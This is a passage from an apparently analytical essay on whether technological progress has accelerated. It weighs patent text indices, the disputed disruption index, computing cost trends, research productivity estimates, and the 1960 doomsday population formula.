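Kelly and colleagues then compare patents in pairs. Similarity runs from 0, if two patents have no terms in common, to 1, if they use the same terms in the same proportions. They weight the terms in both patents as of the date of the earlier one, so Tesla's phrase still counts toward the similarity between his patent and a 1990 patent for an alternating-current ignition system. Most pairs have little in common, with a median similarity of about 0.08.

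For each patent, they add up its similarity to every patent filed in the previous five years ($BS$) and to every patent filed in the next ten ($FS$). The patent's importance is the ratio of the two:

$$q = \frac{FS}{BS}$$

An ordinary patent in a large, stable field might have a forward total of 1,000 and a backward total of 500, for a score of 2. A patent that opens up a new field might have totals of only 400 and 80, but its score would be 5.

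Scores also drift over time as language changes and the number of patents grows. To correct for this, Kelly and colleagues subtract each year's average score from the scores of that year's patents. They define a breakthrough patent as one whose adjusted score is in the top 10% for the whole period. Their index is the number of breakthroughs granted each year, divided by the US population.

### How well the measure works

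Kelly and colleagues tested the text scores on about 250 famous patents, from the telegraph to Google's PageRank algorithm. After the yearly adjustment, these patents rank at the 78th percentile on average, compared with the 50th for patents picked at random. Citation counts with the same adjustment do almost as well, placing them at the 75th. Without the adjustment, the famous patents average the 74th percentile by text score but only the 54th by citations. The main advantage of text is therefore in comparing patents from distant periods.

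The measure still ranks some important inventions far too low. Morse code and pasteurisation, for example, are in the bottom fifth. The famous patents average only the 78th percentile, so some of them must fall outside the top 10% and not count as breakthroughs.

Among patents since 1947, those with higher scores tend to receive more citations. A patent at the 90th percentile of scores receives about 1.5 more citations over ten years than a similar patent at the median, a large difference when the median patent receives three. The score is much more weakly related to a patent's market value, which researchers estimate from how the owner's share price reacts to the grant. The same difference in score adds less than 0.5% to that value.

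A one-standard-deviation rise in the index also predicts 0.5% to 2% higher annual productivity growth over the next ten years. This evidence is weak, because the index has only three large waves and the latest one doesn't fit very well. American productivity growth recovered in 1994–2004 but then fell back, even though the wave of breakthroughs continued.

### The 1930s and the decades after 1980

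The three waves run from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 to the end of the data in 2010. The first includes the telephone and electric lighting. In the second, plastics and chemicals such as PVC and nylon were prominent, and in the third, computing, telecommunications and genetics were. The second wave fits Alexander Field's view that American inventors were unusually productive around 1930, although it starts well before the Depression and ends by 1935.

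The timing of the waves suggests more breakthroughs in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970, since about 25 years of the later period fall within a wave, compared with about five of the earlier one. The index is also per person, and the US population grew from about 123 million in 1930 to 282 million in 2000, so the same value means 2.3 times as many breakthroughs in 2000 as in 1930. But the fifty-year gap between the second and third waves is hard to reconcile with steady acceleration.

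Some of the latest wave, which began after 1985, may come from a greater tendency to patent. If the same share of patents qualified as breakthroughs every year, the index would follow the number of patents. Patents per person were roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, dipped between 1930 and 1980, and then rose steeply. More patenting can't explain the wave of 1920–35, so the share of patents that qualified as breakthroughs must have risen then.

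Software adds to this problem. When companies start patenting something they hadn't patented before, the first patents look influential because many similar ones follow. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, and subtracting yearly averages doesn't fix it, because the effect is much larger in some fields than in others. They also acknowledge that their ten-year window undervalues inventions that took longer to catch on.

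Kelly and colleagues also built an index from citations, which shows a far larger contrast between the two periods, with the decades after 1980 far exceeding everything before the Second World War. They attribute this mostly to the limits of citation data, because they consider the inventions of 1850–1940 at least comparable in importance to recent ones. So the text index is good evidence that breakthroughs became more common again after 1985, but weaker evidence that the recent wave was larger than the one around 1930.

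Better ways of comparing texts could also change the measured size of the waves. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) finds that modern language models match people's judgements of which patents are similar much more closely than older word-weighting methods. Kelly and colleagues used a version of the older approach.

### The disruption index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017 to distinguish work that replaces earlier knowledge from work that builds on it. If a patent makes older technology obsolete, later inventors should cite the patent without citing its predecessors. For any patent or paper, the index is:

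$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

$n_i$ is the number of later works that cite the patent but none of its references, $n_j$ is the number that cite both the patent and at least one of its references, and $n_k$ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the patent.

Suppose six later patents cite only the new patent, two cite both it and its references, and four cite only its references. The index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 4) = 0.33. Scores range from −1 to 1, and work that completely displaces its predecessors scores 1.

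Important work can have a low score. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham on calculating electronic structure contributed to a Nobel Prize but scores −0.22, because it made existing theorems more useful. The 1953 paper by James Watson and Francis Crick on the structure of DNA, which also contributed to a Nobel Prize, scores 0.62 because it displaced rival models.

*The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) applies the index to 25 million papers from 1945–2010 and about 3.5 million American patents from 1976–2010, counting citations from the first five years after each work appeared. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2023, covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents across six datasets. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls in the average score.

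| Field | Average at start | Average in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science papers, from 1945 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Physical science papers, from 1945 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Computing and communications patents, from 1980 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Drug and medical patents, from 1980 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Since the patents start in 1976, they can't show whether 1930–1970 was more disruptive than 1970–2010. The papers go back further, but they concern science rather than technology. Their scores also fell fastest in the early part of the period, when American productivity was growing quickly. So even if the decline is real, the index is a poor guide to how fast technology was changing the economy.

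Park and colleagues also found that the verbs in titles shifted over time from words such as "make" and "produce" toward words such as "improve" and "use". The ratio of different words to total words in paper titles fell by at least 76.5% in every field. This drop is weak evidence, because the ratio tends to fall as the number of titles grows, even if people write as before.

They doubt that researchers are simply running out of easy discoveries, since it would be surprising if every field ran out at a similar rate. They suggest that researchers now draw on a narrower range of earlier work. Citations have become more concentrated on the most popular works, researchers cite themselves more, and the works they cite are older. But a similar decline in every field could also come from a flaw in the measure.

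### Longer reference lists

One possible flaw is that the index falls when authors cite more works. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, point out that reference lists have grown much longer. A later work is more likely to cite something on a longer list, which raises $n_k$ and pushes the score towards zero.

Suppose the inventor in the earlier example had listed twice as many references. One of the six patents that cited only the new patent might also cite one of the extra references, and the number of patents citing only the references might rise from 4 to 12. The index would fall from 0.33 to (5 − 3) / (5 + 3 + 12) = 0.10, although the invention is the same.

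Park and colleagues had already tried several versions of the index that adjust for the growth in citations, and the decline remained. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025), Petersen's team reanalysed 7.8 million papers from 1995–2015 and concluded that, after their adjustments, the trend was too small to distinguish from noise. According to The Economist, they thought disruptiveness might even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

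That result is little evidence about the original finding, because most of the reported decline came before 1995. The sample also left out papers with fewer than ten references, which may have excluded some of the most disruptive work. The mechanical effect is real, but it is unclear how much of the long-run decline it explains.

### Records without references

Missing references are a more serious problem. If a database lists no references for a paper, $n_j$ and $n_k$ are both zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such records produced most of the reported decline.

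They found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, between 4% and 5% of each dataset. Park and colleagues hadn't noticed this spike because a fault in their plotting software dropped the highest values from the chart. Their averages still included these works.

The share of records without references fell over time, and this alone can create a steep decline in the average score. Suppose 30% of an early year's records have no references and score 1, while the rest average 0.02. The overall average is 0.31. If the share without references later falls to 2%, the overall average drops to 0.04, even though the other records still average 0.02.

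Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that had a perfect score and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. When they removed all works with a perfect score, the decline nearly vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

They also re-examined a test that Park and colleagues had used to rule out changes in citation habits as the cause of the decline. The test shuffles citations at random while keeping the number each work makes and receives. The shuffled networks showed almost the same decline as the real ones, because a work with no recorded references still has none after the shuffle.

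Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They still found a significant decline when they used their critics' dataset, index and statistical model, and they describe it as equal to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's.

This defence supports the original claim less than it appears to. With tens of millions of papers, even a tiny change can be statistically significant. In one of the reply's regressions, which treats works without references separately, the average score for papers in 1969 is only about 0.013 lower than in 1945, whereas averages in the original study fell by at least 0.36 over the whole period. If a change as small as the corrected one matches the gap between ordinary and Nobel-winning papers, the index may not be a very good way to identify great discoveries.

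*Nature* published a version of the critique and a new reply on 12 August 2026. The published critique is titled "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to VUB (2026), the critics' university in Brussels. This is a more cautious claim than that of the 2024 preprint. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, the reply reported that a fifth of the works in the critics' main dataset were not research. They included editorials, obituaries and children's books, which often have no references to record.

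This criticism of that dataset is fair, but it can't be the whole answer. Holst and colleagues also removed the perfect scores from the data Park and colleagues had released for their original papers, and the decline almost disappeared again.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the original study used Web of Science, a commercial database whose records the researchers were not allowed to share (Curry and Waltman 2026, *Disruption eruption*). In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved, though a compromise might be emerging. On present evidence, missing references seem to explain most of the decline for papers and a good part of it for patents, leaving a smaller decline that may be real.

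### The 2026 inventory of studies

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on the question, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of its five authors, so the list is not an independent check on their original paper.

The paper draws on a search of 1,587 works that cite any of four papers on disruption, two of them by Funk and his co-authors, and on other works added by hand. It leaves out the separate literature on breakthrough innovation, which includes the text index of patents.

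The studies also overlap in data and method. Twenty use the Microsoft Academic Graph database, and many use the disruption index or a similar measure, so one flaw could affect many results. The inventory even lists the analysis by Holst and colleagues as evidence of decline, because a significant downward trend remained after their corrections.

Studies that don't use citations are a better check. James Bessen and co-authors measured how often rivals displace an industry's leading firms. The rate rose from 1970 until the late 1990s and then fell sharply. This supports a decline in disruption after 2000 but not the earlier decline, which accounts for most of the fall in the disruption index for patents.

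Other researchers have compared mobile phones, cars, Brazilian forró songs and Japanese woodblock prints by their features. The earliest phones and cars tend to score highest, but this may be partly because the data contain few earlier models to compare them with.

The inventory also reports several exceptions:

- **Highly disruptive papers:** A 2025 study of 41 million papers found that the share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Park and colleagues had found similar stability for both papers and patents.
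- **Patents after 2008:** Jeffrey Macher and co-authors added references to patents from before 1976, which the usual data omit. The decline became more modest, and the number of highly disruptive patents rebounded after 2008, especially in information technology.
- **AI research and AI patents:** Xuli Tang and co-authors found that the average disruptiveness of AI papers fell from 1950 to 2014 and then rose as deep learning spread. Likun Cao and Xintong Cai found that AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020 in nearly every subfield.

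The two AI results could both be right, since researchers may have been abandoning older methods while companies patented applications of the new ones. But the papers in Tang's study end in 2019, so the upturn covers only a few years.

Wu and colleagues argue that exceptions like these are evidence against a measurement error, which should affect every field in the same way. This argument isn't very strong, because reference habits and the quality of records also differ between fields. The stable number of highly disruptive papers also calls for some caution, because any work with missing references gets the maximum score unless researchers exclude it.

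### How breakthroughs can increase while the average falls

The number of highly disruptive patents can rise while the average patent becomes less disruptive, as long as the number of other patents grows faster. In the table's invented example, highly disruptive patents score 0.80 and all others score 0.02.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All patents | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Highly disruptive patents | 5,000 | 7,500 |
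| Share that are highly disruptive | 10% | 3.75% |
| Average score | 0.098 | 0.049 |

Inventors produce 50% more highly disruptive patents in the later year, but the average score halves because they also produce more ordinary ones. Those additional patents don't make the best ones any worse. As with the lists of inventions, the number of highly disruptive patents matters more than the average score for judging how fast technology is changing.

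Kelly and colleagues subtract the average score of each year's patents, so their text index can't show a fall in that average. If every patent in 2000 scored half a point lower than a similar patent in 1930, the adjustment would remove the difference. The index shows how many patents stand out from others of the same year, which is compatible with a decline in the importance of the typical patent.

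The two measures also capture different qualities. A patent on a better transistor could count as a breakthrough by the text measure because it inspires thousands of similar patents, but have a lower disruption score because later inventors continue to cite the older transistor patents. Alex Yang compared a text-based breakthrough measure with the disruption index for more than six million patents from 1980 to 2017. According to Wu and colleagues, the disruption index fell steadily, while the text measure rose and fell with the business cycle.

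A text-based measure by Donald Bowen and co-authors covers both forty-year spans. It scores American patents from 1930 to 2010 by how quickly the use of their vocabulary is growing, on the view that disruptive patents use terms that are spreading fast. Wu and colleagues report that the average score declined markedly after 1950 and was about a quarter of its peak by 2010, even after adjusting for the type of technology and the inventors' location. The measure avoids the problems with citations and suggests that the typical patent was more disruptive at mid-century. But slower growth in the use of this vocabulary could also mean that technical language had matured, so the measure is only indirect evidence about the inventions themselves.

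The fall in Bowen's average also doesn't imply that the total declined. The United States granted about 43,000 patents for inventions in 1950 and about 220,000 in 2010, roughly five times as many. If the average fell to a quarter and the scores can be added up, the total grew by a factor of about 1.3 over those 60 years. Doubling every decade would have multiplied it by 64.

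## Computing and the effort behind its progress

Computing provides the best evidence for the view that technology has advanced faster since 1970, because the cost of a calculation fell faster than before. But companies needed many more researchers to sustain that decline, so the same history can also support the view that new ideas are getting harder to find.

### The cost of a calculation since 1850

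*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compiles data on 253 ways of computing, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. It measures how fast each one performs standard tasks, where one unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 7 trillion times as much computing in 2006 as in 1850.

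Nearly all of this improvement came after 1944, the best-fitting year for the break in the trend. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. Nordhaus estimates that computing improved by about 3% a year until the 1940s, probably close to the average for the whole economy, and by about 45% a year after 1945. These rates are continuously compounded, so 45% means a dollar buys 57% more computing after one year.

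The table gives the rates from his statistical fit to prices. By this method, the improvement before 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero.

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
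| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

At these rates, a dollar bought about 43,000 times as much computing in 1970 as in 1930, and about 70 million times as much in 2006 as in 1970. The later gain is far more than 16 times the earlier one, so computing easily passes the test of Kurzweil's decade-doubling claim. The average growth rate also rose, from 27% a year in 1930–70 to 50% in 1970–2006, but mostly because the first period includes fifteen years of mechanical calculators. Between 1945 and 1970 the average was 42%.

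Kurzweil described a smoother acceleration. His chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* plots calculations per second per $1,000. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The table instead shows a sudden break, then three decades of slowing growth, then a second speed-up after 1985. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

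The two accounts differ most before 1950. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would make computing about 10,000 times cheaper, whereas the rates in the table imply a factor of about 12. Estimates for the early machines can differ by a factor of three, which is too little to explain this gap. The choice of machines may explain more of it, since a line through the few fastest machines of the 1940s would rise much more steeply than a line fitted to all of them. The larger set seems the better guide to what most buyers could get.

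Such a long series could drift because it joins several different tests. The early ones mostly measure addition speed, while modern ones include tasks such as image recognition. To check, Nordhaus tested a 1.7-gigahertz personal computer on simple additions and multiplications. By that measure it was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the 410 billion in his index.

In official statistics, computer prices have fallen much more slowly, by roughly 20% a year since 1969 compared with about 50% in this series. This is partly because people who buy a computer are buying more than computation. In late 2005, a $218 processor came inside an $809 computer, and the disk drives, case and software did not get cheaper as quickly. The 50% figure is therefore right for the price of computation but probably overstates the benefit to someone buying a computer.

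### After clock speeds stalled

The series ends in 2006, just as one source of improvement, rising clock speed, was running out. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second, and it had grown by about 28% a year between the 1990s and 2000–06. Engineers achieved this by shrinking transistors and lowering their voltage, which kept heat under control. By the mid-2000s they could not lower the voltage much further without the transistors leaking current, and faster chips would have overheated. Most desktop processors have run at roughly 3 to 5 gigahertz since then.

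Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip, which helps only if a program can divide its work among them. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts growth in single-processor performance at 52% a year in 1986–2003, 23% in 2003–11, 12% in 2011–15 and about 3.5% after that.

The slowdown was milder for calculations that can be done in parallel. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that computing per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021 for graphics processors, which do many calculations at once and are used heavily by AI developers. Doubling had taken only about one year in 1985–2006, though the comparison with earlier machines is rough because the figures for graphics processors use manufacturers' theoretical top speeds. Computing per dollar therefore kept growing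 exponentially but at a lower rate, which is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's ever-shorter doubling times.

### How unusual computing is

Other technologies improve much more slowly. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts 97% of the US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 technologies and estimates how fast each one improves.

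Long records of performance exist for only about 30 technologies. Among these, the fastest improvers tend to have patents that are central in the network of citations, meaning that they often lie on the chains of citations linking other patents. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to predict the rate for every technology:

$$k = c\,e^{6.22X-4.97}$$

Here $k$ is the yearly improvement, $X$ is the average centrality of a technology's patents on a scale from 0 to 1, and $c$ corrects for fitting the equation in logarithms. Without the correction, the equation predicts improvement of about 4% a year at a centrality of 0.3, 15% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.8.

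| Technology | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Software for managing computer networks | 228.8% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Electric motors | 8.8% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% |
| Candles | 2.8% |

The 1,757 technologies improve by an average of 19% a year, but more than 60% of them improve by less than 12.5%. Only 201 improve faster than the 36.5% that the researchers give for integrated chips, and more than half of those are in computing and communications.

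These figures are predictions rather than measurements. The highest are the least certain, because few people have measured the performance of software over long periods. The method also assigns each technology a single constant rate, so it can't show whether any of them accelerated. Still, the centrality of patents had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rates, so the predictions are good evidence that computing is far from typical.

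Computing was also a small part of the economy for most of the century. According to Nordhaus, computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. An improvement in one kind of capital raises output roughly in proportion to its share. If capital earns 30% of national income and computing improves by 45% a year, computing would add 0.3 × 0.001 × 45 = 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in 1945 and 0.3 × 0.023 × 45 = 0.3 points in 2000. The second figure is probably somewhat low, because computers wear out quickly and must earn more per dollar of value than buildings do. Even so, computing could improve enormously while productivity in the whole economy grew slowly.

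### More researchers for the same progress

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later lowered his forecast, and "Moore's law" now usually means doubling every two years. Achieving this progress took a growing number of people, though it looks automatic on a chart.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure how much progress each researcher produces:

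$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the technology}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

They estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. A laboratory whose budget doubles only because salaries have doubled therefore counts as making the same effort as before.

Doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year. If we set the number of researchers in 1971 at 1, research productivity that year was 35. By 2014 chips were still improving at about the same rate, but the number of researchers had risen to 18, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, to 35 / 18 = 1.9. On average, it halved roughly every ten years.

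They made similar calculations for many other fields. For medicine, they compared years of life saved with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on a disease.

| Output | Measure of research | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | Semiconductor research | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | Seeds only | −9.9% |
| Corn yields | Seeds and crop protection | −6.2% |
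| Cotton yields | Seeds and crop protection | +1.3% |
| New drugs approved | Pharmaceutical research | −3.5% |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | Publications | −3.7% |
| Years of life saved from cancer | Publications | −0.6% |
| Years of life saved from cancer | Clinical trials | −5.7% |
| TFP in the whole US economy | All research | −5.1% |

Research productivity fell in nearly every case, but the size of the fall depends heavily on how we measure effort. In cancer research, productivity takes more than a century to halve if we measure effort by publications, and about twelve years if we measure it by clinical trials.

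For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that the number of effective researchers has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s and that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The second factor is larger because TFP growth has slowed. Even if it had not slowed, research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of 23, so the result is fairly robust to the dispute about productivity in the 1930s.

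A simple model shows what this implies for growth. Suppose that each improvement makes the next one harder:

$$\text{growth rate} = \delta \, S \, A^{-\beta}$$

$S$ is the number of researchers, $A$ is the level of the technology, $\delta$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For $A$ to grow at a constant rate, $S$ must grow $\beta$ times as fast as $A$. The number of chip researchers grew by about 6.7% a year while density grew by 35%, so $\beta$ is about 0.19.

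This model implies that if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, chips would have become about a thousand times denser by 2014, instead of about three million times. Moore's law therefore resulted from a steady increase in effort and would have slowed without it.

In the same model, however, chips look like a favourable case. Each doubling of density required only about 14% more researchers to keep growth constant. For the whole economy, $\beta$ is about 3, so each doubling of TFP required about eight times as many researchers. Research productivity in semiconductors fell quickly because the technology advanced so far.

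*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, argues that people also get better at finding ideas, and that over the long run this has generally outweighed the growing difficulty. That could continue while the number of researchers keeps rising, but research can't take up a growing share of the workforce forever.

### Transistors and chess ratings

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and much of their result depends on this choice. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. At a constant growth rate, engineers would have added about 900 transistors to a chip in the first year and about 12 million in the last, some 13,000 times as many. Even if there had already been 18 times as many researchers in 2000, each would have added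 about 700 times as many transistors as a researcher in 1971.

Percentages still seem more sensible for chips, because an extra thousand transistors was a great advance in 1971 and is trivial today. But the finding then shows only that each researcher contributes less to exponential growth, not that each achieves less in every sense. If TFP normally grows by constant amounts, as Philippon argues, percentage growth per researcher would fall even if each year's research added as much as the last.

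Chess programs are another case in which the unit matters. Players' strength is measured by Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference $d$ between two players' ratings:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A player rated 50 points above an opponent should score 57%, and a player rated 400 points above should score 91%.

Traditional chess programs choose a move by searching through possible continuations. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, but with a standard method for skipping lines that can't affect the choice, searching one move deeper takes only about six times as much computing. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson, a creator of the program Belle, had versions that searched to different depths play each other. Each extra move of depth added around 200 rating points, with smaller gains at the greatest depths. The rating therefore rises roughly linearly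 as computing grows exponentially, with 36 times the computing adding about 400 points and 216 times adding about 600.

The historical record looks similar. Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best programs gained around 50 points a year over four decades, and that roughly half of this gain came from faster hardware. Her estimates for hardware are very noisy, but the gain was steady while computing per dollar grew by a factor of many millions.

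Elo ratings are logarithmic, since an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of scoring against a fixed opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, so it would be wrong to conclude that most of this computing was wasted. Chess does show that exponential growth in computing need not produce exponential growth in the results people care about, and that whether it does can depend on the scale used to measure those results.

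### Are ideas scarcer, or just less useful for growth?

Bloom and colleagues mostly infer the flow of ideas from growth in output. If weaker competition or new regulations slowed growth, their method would show a fall in research productivity even if researchers found as many ideas as before. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than to find.

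Fort and colleagues tested this by counting ideas separately from growth, in a study that offers one explanation for slow growth in recent decades. They linked census records on almost all private nonfarm US employers from 1977 to 2021 with the firms' patents. Between 1977–81 and 2012–16, inflation-adjusted research spending nearly tripled, and patents per dollar of research rose by about half.

Their broad sample matters because among publicly listed companies, which many earlier studies used, patents per dollar ended lower than they began. But these companies' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%, so they are a poor guide to the whole country.

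Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. In 1977–81, when a firm spent 10% more on research, it received about 2.5% more patents. In 2012–16, it received nearly 5% more. Patents rose by less than spending in both periods, which implies diminishing returns, but the returns diminished less steeply in the later period. These figures don't prove that the spending caused the patents.

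More patents would mean little if their quality had collapsed. The number of breakthrough patents per research dollar, based on Kelly and colleagues' text measure, surged in the middle of the period and then fell, but ended above its starting level. But in the April 2025 version of their paper, Fort and colleagues found that the market value of a firm's patents became less responsive to its research spending. They suggested that the way ideas turn into sales may have changed, but the ideas may also have become less important.

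Their method of adjusting for inflation doesn't explain the disagreement. They use consumer prices rather than the wages of skilled workers, which have generally risen faster. Using wages would make measured research effort grow more slowly, so patents per unit of effort would rise even more.

Different definitions explain some of the discrepancy. Fort and colleagues divide new patents by research spending, whereas Bloom and colleagues divide the *percentage* growth in ideas by the number of researchers. The same number of new ideas is a smaller percentage when more ideas already exist. The US patent office issued patent number 4 million in 1976 and number 10 million in 2018, so the total grew by a factor of about 2.5. If patents per dollar rose by a factor of 1.5, percentage growth per dollar was 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 times its earlier level, a fall of about 40%. This calculation is crude, because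 the total includes foreign and expired patents, but it suggests that ideas could have become harder to find in the sense that matters for exponential growth. The fall would still be much smaller than the more than 80% that a 5% annual decline would produce.

Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. Firms have become more willing to patent, which would make research look more productive than it is. Other inventions are never patented, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* points out that patent counts miss much of the innovation in online shopping, financial services and social networks. These problems bias the count in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is larger.

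Fort and colleagues find that the link between patents and growth within firms has become stronger. In 1977–82, when a firm's patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth common to all patenting firms declined after the early 2000s.

This common part includes the benefits that firms get from each other's ideas. If those benefits shrank, companies may have become better at excluding rivals, which would be a problem with how ideas spread. Or new ideas may have been narrower and less useful to other firms, which would be close to what Bloom and colleagues claim. The data can't yet separate these explanations.

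The critique is therefore strongest for the whole economy, where many things other than research affect growth, and much weaker for semiconductors, where engineers can count the transistors on a chip directly. Weaker competition in other industries can't explain why it took 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the transistor count every two years.

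## World population and output over the long run

Chipmakers kept to Moore's law by hiring more and more researchers, which is easier in a growing population. For most of history, better technology also increased the population by letting the same land feed more people. If more people then invented more technology, growth should have sped up as the population grew. Estimates going back thousands of years suggest that it did until about 1970. The years 1930–2010 look unusual by comparison because growth in world population and output peaked in the middle of that period.

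### The doomsday formula

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Biologists often assume that an animal population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because the animals compete for food. The three researchers reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, starting from the time of Christ, and obtained:

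$$N = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. As $t$ approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and the predicted population grows without limit. The predicted date was Friday, 13 November 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. The formula's typical error on past data was only about 7%.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
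|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Soon afterwards the formula's predictions became far too high. In October 2026, weeks before that date, there were only about 8.3 billion people.

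The web post *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that the formula failed because it ignores limited resources. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, since food production per person rose while birth rates fell. The post's more damaging point is that a doomsday around 2100 fits the data reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17 instead of 0.99, so the data never determined the date to within five or six years.

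The 1960 article had a serious purpose, which was to argue that people should deliberately limit births to a little over two children per family. Women worldwide now have about 2.2 children on average, down from about five in 1960, although few governments set out to reach that number.

### Why the formula reaches infinity

Suppose an economy of size 1 grows at 2% a year, and its growth rate is proportional to its size. It will grow at 4% when it reaches size 2 and at 8% when it reaches size 4. In symbols:

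$$\frac{dY}{dt} = 0.02\,Y^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Y = \frac{1}{1-0.02\,t}$$

The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. The total time never exceeds 50 years, however many doublings we add, so the formula reaches infinity in year 50. An economy that kept growing at 2% a year would be only 2.7 times its original size by then.

The growth rate doesn't have to rise in full proportion to size for the formula to reach infinity in finite time. If the growth rate is proportional to $Y^B$, this takes $1/(0.02B)$ years for any $B$ above zero, which is 50 years if $B$ is 1 and 100 years if $B$ is 0.5. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential and $Y$ never reaches infinity.

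### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for why population growth might follow such a rule. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population expands until income per person is back at a fixed level, so technology determines how many people there are. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. Together they give:

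$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = g\,p, \qquad p \propto A^{1/(1-\alpha)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\dot p}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $p$ is population, $g$ is research output per person, and a dot means change per year. The term $1-\alpha$ is land's share of income. If that share is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. In this model, the population growth rate is proportional to population, which is the case $B = 1$.

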